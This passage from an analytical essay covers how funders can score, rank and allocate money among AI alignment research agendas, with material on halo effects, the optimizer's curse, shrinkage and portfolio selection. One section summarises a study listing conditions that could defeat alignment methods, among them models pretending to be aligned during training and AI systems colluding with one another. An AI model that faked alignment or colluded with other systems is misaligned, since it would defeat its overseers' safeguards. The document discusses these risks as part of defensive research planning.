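Reasoning, evaluation and control rank above explainability and access control in every calculation. The order within each group changes, so the funder should report an unranked top three and bottom two. This is less precise than the published ranking appears to be, but it is enough to decide which three areas deserve a closer look.

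Raters may judge each candidate by contrast with the rest of the list. A spreadsheet can't detect this, because it reuses the ratings they have already given. To check for it, the funder can give a randomly chosen half of the raters a list with one extra candidate, then compare the two groups' ratings of the candidates on both lists. With ten raters, only a large difference would stand out from ordinary disagreement.

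These calculations also don't test the ratings themselves. Reasoning's 5.00 for importance comes from only three raters, and if one of them had given it a 3, reasoning's product would have fallen below those of evaluation and control.

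## Allowing for correlated criteria and correlated errors

Ratings on different criteria often rise and fall together. Two criteria may measure the same thing, both may depend on how hard alignment turns out to be, or a rater who likes an agenda may rate it higher on every criterion. Each cause needs a different remedy, but removing candidates or varying the weights in a spreadsheet won't reveal which one is responsible.

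### Counting one advantage twice

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, raters judged tractability by what a fixed amount of extra funding would achieve, so a funder who scores neglectedness separately counts it twice.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the next $1 million did 0.8 units of good in multi-agent safety and 0.625 units in interpretability. If raters estimate tractability as progress per extra $1 million, multiplying importance by tractability gives exactly these figures, and multi-agent safety scores 1.3 times as high as interpretability. Multi-agent safety also scores eight times as high on neglectedness, so multiplying by that as well makes it look ten times as good.

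However, ratings can correlate without double counting. Suppose a funder scores grants on their likely results and on the number of researchers they will train. Large, well-run groups tend to do well on both, so the scores will correlate, but the funder may have good reason to want both results and training.

To check whether a criterion deserves its own score, the funder can imagine two grants that differ only on that criterion. If two grants would produce the same results but the funder prefers the one that would train two more researchers, training deserves its own score. If two agendas are equally important and would make equal progress with another $10 million, the funder has no reason to prefer the one with the smaller budget, so neglectedness should not be a separate criterion.

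### When a trade-off depends on a third criterion

Even criteria that measure different things can't always be added. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) allows addition only when the criteria have "mutual preferential independence", which means that how much of one criterion a person would give up for a given gain in another doesn't depend on performance on any third criterion.

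A funder who adds up importance, tractability and researchers trained breaks this condition. Suppose each trained researcher is worth 0.1 units of good, and a change of plan would train more people but cut a project's chance of success from 40% to 20%. If success would do 10 units of good, the change loses 2 units of expected good, and the project would have to train 20 more researchers to make up for it. If success would do only 1 unit of good, two more researchers would be enough. The exchange rate between tractability and training depends on importance, so no fixed set of weights can be right for every grant.

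One practical warning sign in the guide is that people asked to make a trade-off reply "it depends" and mention another criterion. The guide suggests changing the criteria before trying a more complicated formula. Here, multiplying importance by tractability before adding the value of training removes the problem.

ITN's factors pass the test because doubling tractability makes up for halving neglectedness at any level of importance. This is why 80,000 Hours can add the factors' logarithms.

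Even when MCDA meets this condition, UK government policy restricts its use in public spending decisions. Officials can use it to narrow down a long list, but they must compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. Plant similarly advises finishing with explicit calculations for specific projects.

### Estimating world by world

The same unknown can make both importance and tractability uncertain. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* (St Jules, 2020) gives the example of how powerful AI will become, which probably affects how much is at stake and how hard it is to make progress.

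The table compares two invented agendas. Agenda P refines methods that already work on current models, but those methods achieve little if alignment is hard. Agenda Q looks for early signs of misaligned behaviour, and researchers will find much more to study if alignment is hard. In this example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
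|---|---|---|---|
| P: importance | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| P: tractability | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| P: importance × tractability | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Q: importance | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Q: tractability | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Q: importance × tractability | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |

A rater who averages each factor first will give both agendas 5.5 × 0.55, or 3.025. But Q's expected value is five times P's. With I for importance, T for tractability and E for the average over the possible worlds, the general rule is:

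E(I × T) = E(I) × E(T) + Cov(I, T)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. It is −2.025 for P and +2.025 for Q.

St Jules shows how to bound the error without knowing the covariance. The error can't exceed the product of the two factors' standard deviations, which here is 4.5 × 0.45, or 2.025, so P and Q are the two extreme cases. A second bound is easier to use. If raters are sure that tractability is between half and twice its average, the expected value is between half and twice the product of the averages, however uncertain importance is.

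No single limit on the error holds in every case. If an agenda matters in only one world out of a hundred, and can make progress only in that same world, multiplying its average importance by its average tractability understates its value by a factor of 100.

Readers of the post doubted that this mattered in practice. One worried that the mathematics would give "a sheen of precision" to a rough tool. Another asked for an example of these errors leading an organization to a wrong decision, and St Jules could offer only a neglectedness score that perhaps should have been negative. The objection is reasonable when comparing world problems, which can differ by factors of thousands, but a fivefold gap like the one between P and Q matters to a funder choosing among alignment agendas.

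Raters can solve this by estimating importance and tractability separately for each world and multiplying the two estimates within each world before averaging across worlds. With five agendas and two worlds, each rater gives 20 ratings instead of ten.

The funder also needs a probability for each world, but the ranking may not depend much on it. P is worth 1 in either world, so Q is better whenever the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 9%. People who disagree strongly about how hard alignment is could still agree to prefer Q. They do need to mean the same thing by "hard", such as "training methods that work on today's models stop working on much more capable ones". The funder can use the same estimates to see which agendas would fail together, which matters when dividing the budget.

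### Averaging scores on a logarithmic scale

Raters who are unsure of a score often enter the middle of the range they think plausible. On a logarithmic scale this understates the expected value, and the error is largest for long shots.

St Jules gives the example of a 10% chance of 1 billion and a 90% chance of 1 million. The expected value is about 101 million, which is 16.0 points on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. The two outcomes score 18 and 12, with a weighted average of 12.6. Averaging the scores therefore understates the expected value by 3.4 points, or a factor of 50. St Jules's figure of about two points for this gap comes from natural logarithms mislabelled as base 10.

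Averaging logarithmic scores causes only a small error when the range is narrow. A rater who thinks 3 and 5 are equally likely, for example, should enter 4.5 rather than 4. But for an agenda such as alignment theory, which might achieve nothing or prove decisive, the error could be large enough to change the ranking. Raters should average their estimates in ordinary units, then convert the result to a logarithm.

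### Halo effects in grant review

The halo effect pushes a rater's errors on different criteria in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Suppose a rater's errors on the three ITN factors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 0.87 points, or a factor of 2.7. If the rater's general opinion of the agenda moves all three together, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, or a factor of 5.6.

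Much of the evidence comes from the NIH, where for many years reviewers scored each application on five criteria and gave it an overall impact score. In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013, of which 71,651 received an overall score. Criterion scores ran from 1 to 9 and overall scores from 10 to 90, with lower numbers better on both.

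| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Change in overall score per point, holding the other criteria constant |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 |

The criteria also correlated with each other, at between 0.55 and 0.75, so the five scores carry much less information than they seem to. The score for environment, meaning the institution's facilities and support, correlates moderately with the overall score but adds almost nothing once the other four are known. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* found a similar pattern in a programme for early-career researchers, with correlations from 0.49 for environment to 0.78 for the research plan.

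These correlations could exist without any halo effect. Eblen and colleagues think good applications tend to be good in every respect, and the cancer institute's evaluation suggests that strong mentors tend to work at strong institutions. Eblen and colleagues couldn't test for a halo effect because their data didn't link scores to the reviewers who gave them.

An experiment provides better evidence. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score summaries of invented proposals. Each reviewer saw one of several versions, in which the approach, the investigator or both were weak. All these versions had the same descriptions of significance, innovation and environment, yet the average scores on those criteria differed:

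| Weak part of the proposal | Significance | Innovation | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.49 |
| Approach | 2.27 | 2.33 | 1.95 |
| Both | 2.41 | 2.50 | 3.01 |

When the investigator was already weak, a weak approach worsened all three scores by about half a point. When the approach was already weak, a weak investigator worsened the environment score by more than a point but changed the other two by less than 0.2.

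Some of this may be sensible inference, since a reviewer could suspect that a good institution would have hired someone better. But that doesn't easily explain why a flawed method should make the institution's facilities look worse. The reviewers worked from summaries and had no discussion, so the effect might be smaller in a real panel. However, a researcher asked to rate a whole agenda also has little specific information about each criterion, so a general impression could easily influence every rating.

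Separate criteria don't necessarily remove prejudice either. *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) compared applications from Black and white researchers, matched on characteristics such as career stage and area of science. Before panels met, Black applicants' overall scores were 0.47 points worse on a nine-point scale. Adjusting for the criterion scores reduced the gap to 0.01.

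This means reviewers combined the criteria in much the same way for both groups. The gap was already in the criterion scores, with Black applicants scoring lower on all five. Erosheva and colleagues list prejudice as one possible cause, along with choice of topic and disadvantages earlier in a career. If prejudice was the cause, it affected all five scores, and scoring the criteria separately did not remove it. Likewise, a rater who dislikes alignment theory could score it lower on both importance and tractability.

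Criterion scores may also be a poor record of why a reviewer reached an overall judgement. The NIH asked reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion to update their criterion scores to match, but only 43% did.

A funder can limit halo effects by having different raters score different criteria. If five of ten raters score importance and the other five score tractability, no rater's enthusiasm for an agenda can raise both scores. However, this halves the number of ratings per criterion, which makes each average's standard error about 40% larger. To keep all ten ratings, the funder can instead have everyone rate all the agendas on importance before rating any of them on tractability.

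If the same people rate both importance and tractability, the funder can compare each rater's importance scores with that rater's own tractability scores and with other raters' tractability scores. If the correlation is 0.7 within raters but 0.3 between them, much of the apparent link between importance and tractability comes from the raters rather than the agendas. With only five agendas, the funder should act only on a large difference between the two correlations.

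### The optimizer's curse

Even if every rating is unbiased and all the errors are independent, the top-ranked candidate is more likely than the others to have had an error in its favour. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner has an estimate at least as high as the truly best candidate's and a true value no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best candidate's estimate, and that error is zero on average.

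The table gives the average overestimate when all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, normally distributed and of the same size.

| Number of candidates | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 21 | about 1.9 |
| 100 | about 2.5 |

A funder choosing among Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas therefore faces a larger overestimate than one choosing among five agendas.

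The overestimate is smaller when some candidates really are better than others, because the best one then tends to win on merit. As the gaps between candidates widen, the overestimate falls more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. With three candidates spaced one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22, and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. Ben-Haim's notes still give 0.22.

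If every estimate is equally uncertain, the top candidate is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than estimated. This matters when deciding whether it meets a fixed funding threshold.

When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the candidate with the highest estimate can be the wrong choice for a funder. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulates a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-studied interventions with 15 speculative ones. True effects vary equally in both groups, but the errors are four times as large for the speculative group. An evaluator who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and this is usually a mistake. Always choosing the well-studied intervention with the highest estimate would save nearly twice as many lives.

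### Shrinking uncertain scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it, with a stronger pull on less reliable scores. Let m be the expected score, τ the standard deviation of true values around it, and s the standard error of the rating:

adjusted score = m + w × (score − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The table applies this to two areas from the survey, assuming that m is 13 and τ is 2. The standard errors are also assumptions, chosen to reflect the number of raters.

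| Area | Raters | Promise score | Standard error | w | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 3 to 4 | 21.25 | 3.0 | 0.31 | 15.5 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 16 | 18.59 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 16.9 |

The order reverses because the higher score comes from so few raters. The result also depends on the assumptions. Forecasting would stay ahead if m were above 16.5 or τ above 3.7, with everything else unchanged. A funder should therefore try several plausible values and treat the two areas as tied if the order keeps changing.

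Funders can estimate these values from the list itself. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can do this. If the scores on a list have a variance of 10 and rating errors account for 6 of it, real differences account for the other 4, so τ is 2. This is feasible with the survey's 76 areas, but five agendas are too few to give a reliable estimate.

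Shrinkage can also discount speculative work too heavily. In titotal's simulation, the true effects of speculative interventions varied no more than those of the others. Alignment theory may be different, because most projects could achieve nothing while a few achieve a great deal. As titotal points out, w depends on the ratio of τ to s. If theory's ratings are twice as uncertain as those for evaluations but its true values are twice as spread out, both should get the same discount. The formula also assumes normal distributions, so it may shrink a high score too much in a field where a few projects do most of the good.

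According to titotal, these difficulties are why the charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't make a general correction for the curse. GiveWell thinks its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. titotal isn't fully convinced, because one intervention can be far more uncertain than another that received equal scrutiny. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, since the evidence comes mainly from follow-ups to a single experiment.

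An alignment funder has no trials to rely on and weaker evidence than GiveWell, so it has more reason to shrink its scores. It should shrink them only once, because if raters have already marked a candidate down for thin evidence, the formula would lower its score again for the same weakness.

### Errors that all the raters share

Some errors affect every candidate alike. If raters overestimate the chance that AI companies will adopt safety research, they may overrate all five agendas by a similar amount. This does little harm to the ranking, and Smith and Winkler showed that such positively correlated errors reduce the optimizer's curse.

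A mistake that all the raters make about one agenda is much worse. They will agree closely, so the standard error estimated from their ratings will be small and shrinkage will leave their score almost unchanged. Adding raters helps very little. Suppose each rating contains a personal error and a shared error, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true standard error is 1.12 for the average of four ratings and 1.03 for the average of 16, and adding more raters can't bring it below 1.

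A funder who suspects a shared error can allow for it by raising s. In the survey example, adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each area lowers the adjusted scores to 14.9 and 15.3, which narrows the gap from 1.4 points to 0.4. The funder is rightly less confident as a result, but still can't tell which area the raters have misjudged, or in which direction.

The survey contains a possible example. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities could also advance dual-use AI capabilities, which have both harmful and useful applications, and that this might offset its safety benefits. Raters scored importance by how far success would reduce the risk of severe harm, and no question covered whether the research might add to that risk. If most raters didn't consider the added risk, shrinking their scores won't account for it. The funder would have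 to ask about harms separately and include some raters who are sceptical of the agenda.

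## Dividing the budget across a portfolio

A funder can use a ranking to decide where the next dollar should go, but must also decide how to divide the whole budget. A funder that ranks alignment theory first, for example, still has to decide whether to give it $5 million or $50 million. An agenda's marginal value falls as its funding grows, so at some point the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

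### From a ranking to a split

Suppose the funder has $60 million to divide among three agendas with logarithmic returns. As before, an agenda's coefficient divided by its total funding in millions gives the good done by the next $1 million. All the numbers are invented.

| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Existing spending | $30M | $10M | $0 |
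| Good done by the next $1M at the start | 0.17 | 0.30 | highest |
| Best grant | $20M | $20M | $20M |
| Total funding afterwards | $50M | $30M | $20M |
| Good done by the next $1M afterwards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The funder can find the best split by moving money from agendas where the last dollar does less good to agendas where it would do more, until the marginal values are equal. They are equal when total spending on each agenda is in the same ratio as the coefficients, 5:3:2. Existing spending and the new budget add up to $100 million, so the best totals are $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. Although theory ranks first at the start and interpretability last, each receives $20 million of the new budget.

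The grants are equal only by coincidence. With a budget of $100 million, interpretability would get $40 million, evaluations $32 million and theory $28 million. A small budget should be split very unevenly, with the first $6.7 million all going to theory. At that point another dollar would do as much good in evaluations as in theory, so the two should share the money until the funder has spent $20 million in total. Interpretability should receive funding only after that.

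Theory starts with no funding, so the formula divides by zero. Adding $1 million to each agenda's spending before taking the logarithm fixes this and changes the best grant for each agenda by at most $0.5 million. With this adjustment, the best split produces 11.7 units of good. Giving everything to theory, the top-ranked agenda, produces 8.2 units, and giving everything to interpretability, which has the highest coefficient, produces 5.4.

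Moderate mistakes reduce the total gain only slightly. If the funder wrongly thinks that interpretability and evaluations both have a coefficient of 4, it will move about $10 million from interpretability to evaluations and lose 2% of the total gain. Ratings often can't separate two good agendas, but a funder can still divide money between them sensibly if both have smoothly diminishing returns.

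### Work that needs a minimum sum

Some work achieves nothing below a certain size. Suppose theory now needs $30 million for a new institute, and any smaller sum is wasted. The funder's choices look like this:

| Grant to theory | Good done by the other two agendas | Good done by theory |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.6 units | 0 |
| $20M | 5.9 units | 0 |
| $30M | 4.8 units | the value of the institute |

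The $20 million grant, which was best before, is now the worst choice. The funder should pay for the whole institute if it would do more than 2.9 units of good, the amount the other agendas would lose, and otherwise give it nothing. If the institute needed $50 million, it would have to do more than 5.5 units of good.

With a threshold, the funder has to compare whole packages instead of marginal values. It can also look for a partner. If someone else paid $10 million of the $30 million, the institute would need to do only 1.8 units of good to justify the remaining $20 million.

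### Three reasons to diversify

Committees often want a balanced set of grants without being sure why, but the best split depends on the reason. Morton, Keisler and Salo (2016), in *Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis for Project Selection*, suggest that the wish for balance may come from a concern for robustness or a sense of fairness. Because the reason is unclear, they write, committees often handle balance informally or require a minimum number of projects of each type.

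Diminishing returns are reason enough to fund several agendas, as in the $60 million example. That example doesn't rely on the funder being risk-averse or on the agendas affecting each other.

Interactions between agendas can favour either spreading the budget or concentrating it. Suppose interpretability and scalable oversight each have a 20% chance of producing a working method without the funder's help, and each $10 million of funding raises an agenda's chance by 20 percentage points. The two agendas succeed or fail independently, and the funder has $20 million.

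| | Chances of success | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money to one agenda | 60% and 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Half to each | 40% and 40% | 64% | 16% |

If safety requires both methods, because one finds problems and the other fixes them, the funder should split the money. If either method would be enough, the funder should concentrate the money on one, since splitting it makes it more likely that both succeed and one is redundant. This comparison assumes constant returns, so the whole difference comes from how the methods interact. In practice, diminishing returns could easily outweigh a four-point gap.

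Morton and colleagues also distinguish between projects that are cheaper to run together and projects that can't start until another is complete. Two agendas might share a computing cluster, for instance, or a training method might depend on a measurement tool that nobody has built yet.

Investors diversify because they are averse to risk. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 model, which underlies much of financial portfolio theory, an investor accepts a lower expected return in exchange for less variance. A person saving for retirement has good reason to do this, because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help.

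A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe has little reason to prefer grants with certain results. One grant might be certain to cut the risk by one percentage point, while another has a 10% chance of cutting it by ten points. The overall probability of catastrophe is the same after either grant, so paying extra for the certain one would only give the funder peace of mind. A foundation may still want some dependable grants for reasons separate from safety, such as keeping its donors' support or its staff's morale.

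Alignment funders also lack the inputs that the financial model requires. Analysts can use years of prices to estimate how shares move together, but alignment agendas have no prices and most will play out only once. Variance is a poor summary of risk when a project is likely to achieve either almost nothing or a great deal. An ordinary investor who buys shares barely changes the company's prospects, while a grant may determine whether a research group exists. Diversifying still makes sense for many alignment funders, but they should justify it by diminishing returns and interactions between agendas.

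### Agendas that fail together

When either of two agendas would be enough, the value of the second depends on whether it can work where the first fails. Suppose each has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%, and the second agenda adds nothing. Replacing it with an independent agenda with a 15% chance of success raises the total to 40.5%.

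Most pairs of agendas fall between these extremes. If the two 30% agendas have a correlation of r, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% minus 21r percentage points. When r is 0.5, that chance is 40.5%, the same as when one of them is paired with the weaker but independent agenda. If the agendas cost the same, a funder should therefore choose the weaker one only when the correlation between the stronger two is above 0.5.

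Nobody can measure that correlation directly, but raters can estimate each agenda's chances separately for a world where alignment is hard and one where it is easy. Suppose the worlds are equally likely and each of these agendas has a 30% chance overall:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda P | 60% | 0% |
| Agenda R | 60% | 0% |
| Agenda S | 0% | 60% |

If P and R are independent within each world, the chance that at least one works is 84% in the easy world and zero in the hard one, or 42% on average. P and S together have a 60% chance in either world. That is better than the 51% for two fully independent agendas, because S can work only in the hard world, where P can't.

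*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find out which alignment methods would fail together. It starts from "defence in depth", the engineering practice of combining several safeguards so that if one fails, the others still provide protection. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

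Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the extra cost or lower performance of a safe system.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
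- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models carry over the lessons of alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers and training rewards what they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
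| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among models, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

All five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, so a developer that relies on all three may have much less protection than it seems. These three methods are also the cheapest to add to current training. Every method except Scientist AI is vulnerable to dangerous generalization from training.

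Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only dangerous generalization would clearly defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training, although they say it's still unclear whether debate works in practice. They also see value in keeping some methods in reserve, in case later models develop a problem that the current approach can't handle.

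These results come from theoretical argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory and uncertain. In places, their discussion is less favourable than their table. For example, they suggest that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. Counting conditions also gives likely and remote ones equal weight. Scientist AI has the fewest conditions, but one of them, that developers won't accept a less capable system, may be the most likely of all.

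The methods don't match a funder's agendas either, because debate, weak-to-strong generalization and iterated amplification all belong to scalable oversight, and evaluations and multi-agent safety aren't in the table. The comparison is most useful as a template. A funder could list its own five agendas against the conditions it worries about, ask raters how likely each condition is, and see which agendas would still help.

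### Covering different assumptions

Proposals to spread alignment research across different assumptions are almost as old as organized funding for it. Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that teams should work from different views of how future AI will be built, since some of those views will turn out to be wrong. The views differ on whether advanced systems will resemble current ones. People who expect a resemblance tend to run experiments on existing models, while others put more effort into theory. The views also differ on whether to specify safe behaviour directly or have systems learn it from people, and whether to build one unified system or many limited parts that check each other.

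Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped to "cover the space of possible reasonable assumptions". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mathematical work on the foundations of AI agents, met this standard because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Krakovna advised grantmakers to keep attracting researchers with different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

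Coverage helps a funder find gaps, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on each one. An assumption that nobody else is exploring might have a 20% chance of being true or a 0.1% chance, and the only test separating the two is whether someone judges the assumption "reasonable". A funder still needs to estimate how likely each assumption is to be true and what research could achieve if it were.

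Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) came closer to doing this. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, safety requires a major scientific effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic said it was taking a "portfolio approach" that concentrated on intermediate scenarios, because research was most likely to change the outcome in those. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would instead use its research to provide evidence that developers should stop.

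Funders would therefore do better to weight each scenario by its probability and by how much their money could change what happens in it than to fund all scenarios equally. Anthropic's statement, which was still on its website in July 2026, describes how one company chose its research. It doesn't include the company's spending on each scenario, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows it.

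### The case for concentrating

Spreading money across many research areas can leave teams too small to do the work. If a funder divided $50 million over two years equally among the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, each would get about $2.4 million, enough for nearly five researchers at $250,000 a year. Dividing the money among the 105 areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues would pay for slightly less than one researcher per area. A lone researcher can do good theoretical work, but probably can't build and maintain the software for large experiments.

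Limited staff time is another reason to concentrate the budget on a few agendas. Three grantmakers can learn two or three agendas well enough to find new teams and notice when a project is failing. If they cover 21, they will depend heavily on other people's opinions.

A small funder also doesn't need to diversify its own grants, because the field's total allocation is what matters. In the $60 million example, a funder with $6 million should give all of it to theory. That would make the field more balanced, even though the funder's grants would look reckless by themselves.

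However, this works only if small funders know what the others are doing. If ten of them each have $6 million and all follow the same reasoning at once, theory gets the whole $60 million and the field gains 8.2 units of good instead of 11.7. They could avoid this by announcing their plans or by giving in turn, each updating the totals before it chooses.

The largest funder can't rely on others to balance the field's portfolio. Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of what Manifund's thirteen funders together plan to give in 2026. If it neglects an agenda, the rest of the field may not have enough money or staff to compensate. Specializing is therefore reasonable for a foundation with a few million dollars, provided it tracks what others fund, but risky for Coefficient.

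### Choosing a set of grants

Portfolio decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing a set of projects under a budget. An early example comes from the US Department of Energy, which had to choose among proposed experiments with solar power. The procedure that Golabi, Kirkwood and Sicherman (1981), in *Selecting a Portfolio of Solar Energy Projects Using Multiattribute Preference Theory*, developed for it has four steps:

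1. Rate each proposal on several measures of technical quality.
2. Combine the ratings into one quality score per proposal.
3. Add the scores of all the proposals in a set to get the value of the set.
4. Have a computer find the set with the highest total that satisfies the budget and any other requirements.

The department used variations of this in four other solar programmes.

The last step can give a different answer from going down a ranked list. Suppose a funder has $10 million and three proposals:

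| Proposal | Cost | Good done | Good per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6M | 9 units | 1.5 |
| B | $5M | 7 units | 1.4 |
| C | $5M | 7 units | 1.4 |

Ranking the proposals by good per dollar puts A first, but funding A leaves $4 million, which is too little for either B or C. Funding B and C instead does 14 units of good rather than 9. A person can see this with three proposals, but 20 proposals make more than a million possible sets.

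Adding up scores assumes that an interpretability grant is worth the same whether it is the first or the tenth. Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, notes that the simple additive model can't represent falling marginal value. A funder can account for it by listing each agenda at several sizes, such as $5 million, $10 million and $20 million, with a separate estimate for each and a rule that allows only one size per agenda. Analysts handle interactions between agendas by adding dummy projects. If interpretability and scalable oversight would duplicate 2 units of each other's benefits, the funder adds a dummy project worth −2 units that the computer must include whenever it picks both.

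The procedure also needs exact scores, which alignment raters can't give. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed a version that accepts ranges. Raters can say that a project is worth between 4 and 6 units, or that one criterion matters more than another without saying by how much. The computer discards a set of projects if another set within the budget scores at least as well for every combination of values in the ranges, and better for at least one. It then checks which projects appear in the remaining sets.

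Here is an invented example in which each grant costs $5 million and the funder has $15 million, enough for three of the five.

| Grant | Good done | Share of remaining sets that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 7 to 9 units | 3 of 3 |
| Interpretability | 4 to 6 units | 2 of 3 |
| Debate | 3 to 5 units | 2 of 3 |
| Theory | 1 to 8 units | 2 of 3 |
| Benchmark upkeep | 1 to 2 units | 0 of 3 |

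Only three of the ten possible sets remain. All three include monitoring and none includes benchmark upkeep, so the funder can approve monitoring immediately and reject benchmark upkeep. No value within either one's range would change that decision, so the funder doesn't need to study them further. The funder should investigate the other three agendas, starting with theory, which has the widest range. If a closer look narrows theory's value to between 6 and 8 units, the funder can approve it too. If the value is between 1 and 3, the funder can drop theory and fund interpretability and debate.

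This may be the most useful part of portfolio decision analysis for a funder short of staff time. But it relies on the true values being within the ranges, and experts usually make their ranges too narrow. Ranges that reflect the real uncertainty about alignment agendas might be so wide that no grant is certain to be chosen or rejected. The funder would then know that its ratings don't support a decision, which a single score for each grant would have hidden.

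### What a score of zero means

Choosing a set of grants, unlike ranking them, requires somebody to decide what not funding a project is worth, because the computer compares funding each project with not funding it. Most analysts set this value at zero without thinking about it. On a scale that runs from 0 for the worst project to 1 for the best, this means that rejecting a project is as bad as carrying out the worst one on the list.

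Clemen and Smith (2009), in *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, show the effect with a fictional consulting firm that has 2,500 days of programmers' time and eight possible projects. The firm scores each project on profit, risk and fit with its main business. One project would lose $13,750, so a score of zero for not doing a project implies that skipping it loses the firm $13,750. It also implies that skipping it carries the highest level of risk.

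Clemen and Smith correct this by assuming that a rejected project earns nothing and adds no risk, which gives it a score of 0.26. Subtracting that from every project leaves their ranking unchanged, but it changes which ones the firm should choose. Projects B, C and D are in the best set either way. The remaining time can go either to project A or to projects E and H:

| | Days needed | Total score | Total after the correction |
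|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 800 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Projects E and H | 750 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

The original method gives E and H 0.26 each regardless of their quality, so two mediocre projects outscore one good one. In general, a baseline that is too low favours sets with many small projects.

Grant panels can easily make the same mistake. If a panel scores proposals from 1 for useless to 5 for excellent, five useless grants of $1 million have the same total score as one excellent grant of $5 million. A ranking wouldn't reveal the error, because it would still put the excellent grant first.

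Clemen and Smith found this mistake in experienced analysts' published work for hospitals, the US National Reconnaissance Office and a telecommunications company. In the telecommunications case, which Liesiö co-authored, leaving out a product counted as making "large losses". Golabi and colleagues, by contrast, had discussed the value of not doing a project and described how they assessed it. Liesiö and Punkka (2014), in *Baseline value specification and sensitivity analysis in multiattribute project portfolio selection*, later developed ways to set the baseline from partial statements of preference.

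Clemen and Smith recommend scoring "not funding" separately for each project. This is particularly useful for alignment grants, because another funder may support the project. If a grant would do 10 units of good and there is a 70% chance that another funder would make it anyway, not funding it has an expected value of 7 units, so funding it adds 3. A grant that costs the same and would do only 5 units of good, but has no other possible backer, is the better choice.

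### An application to energy research

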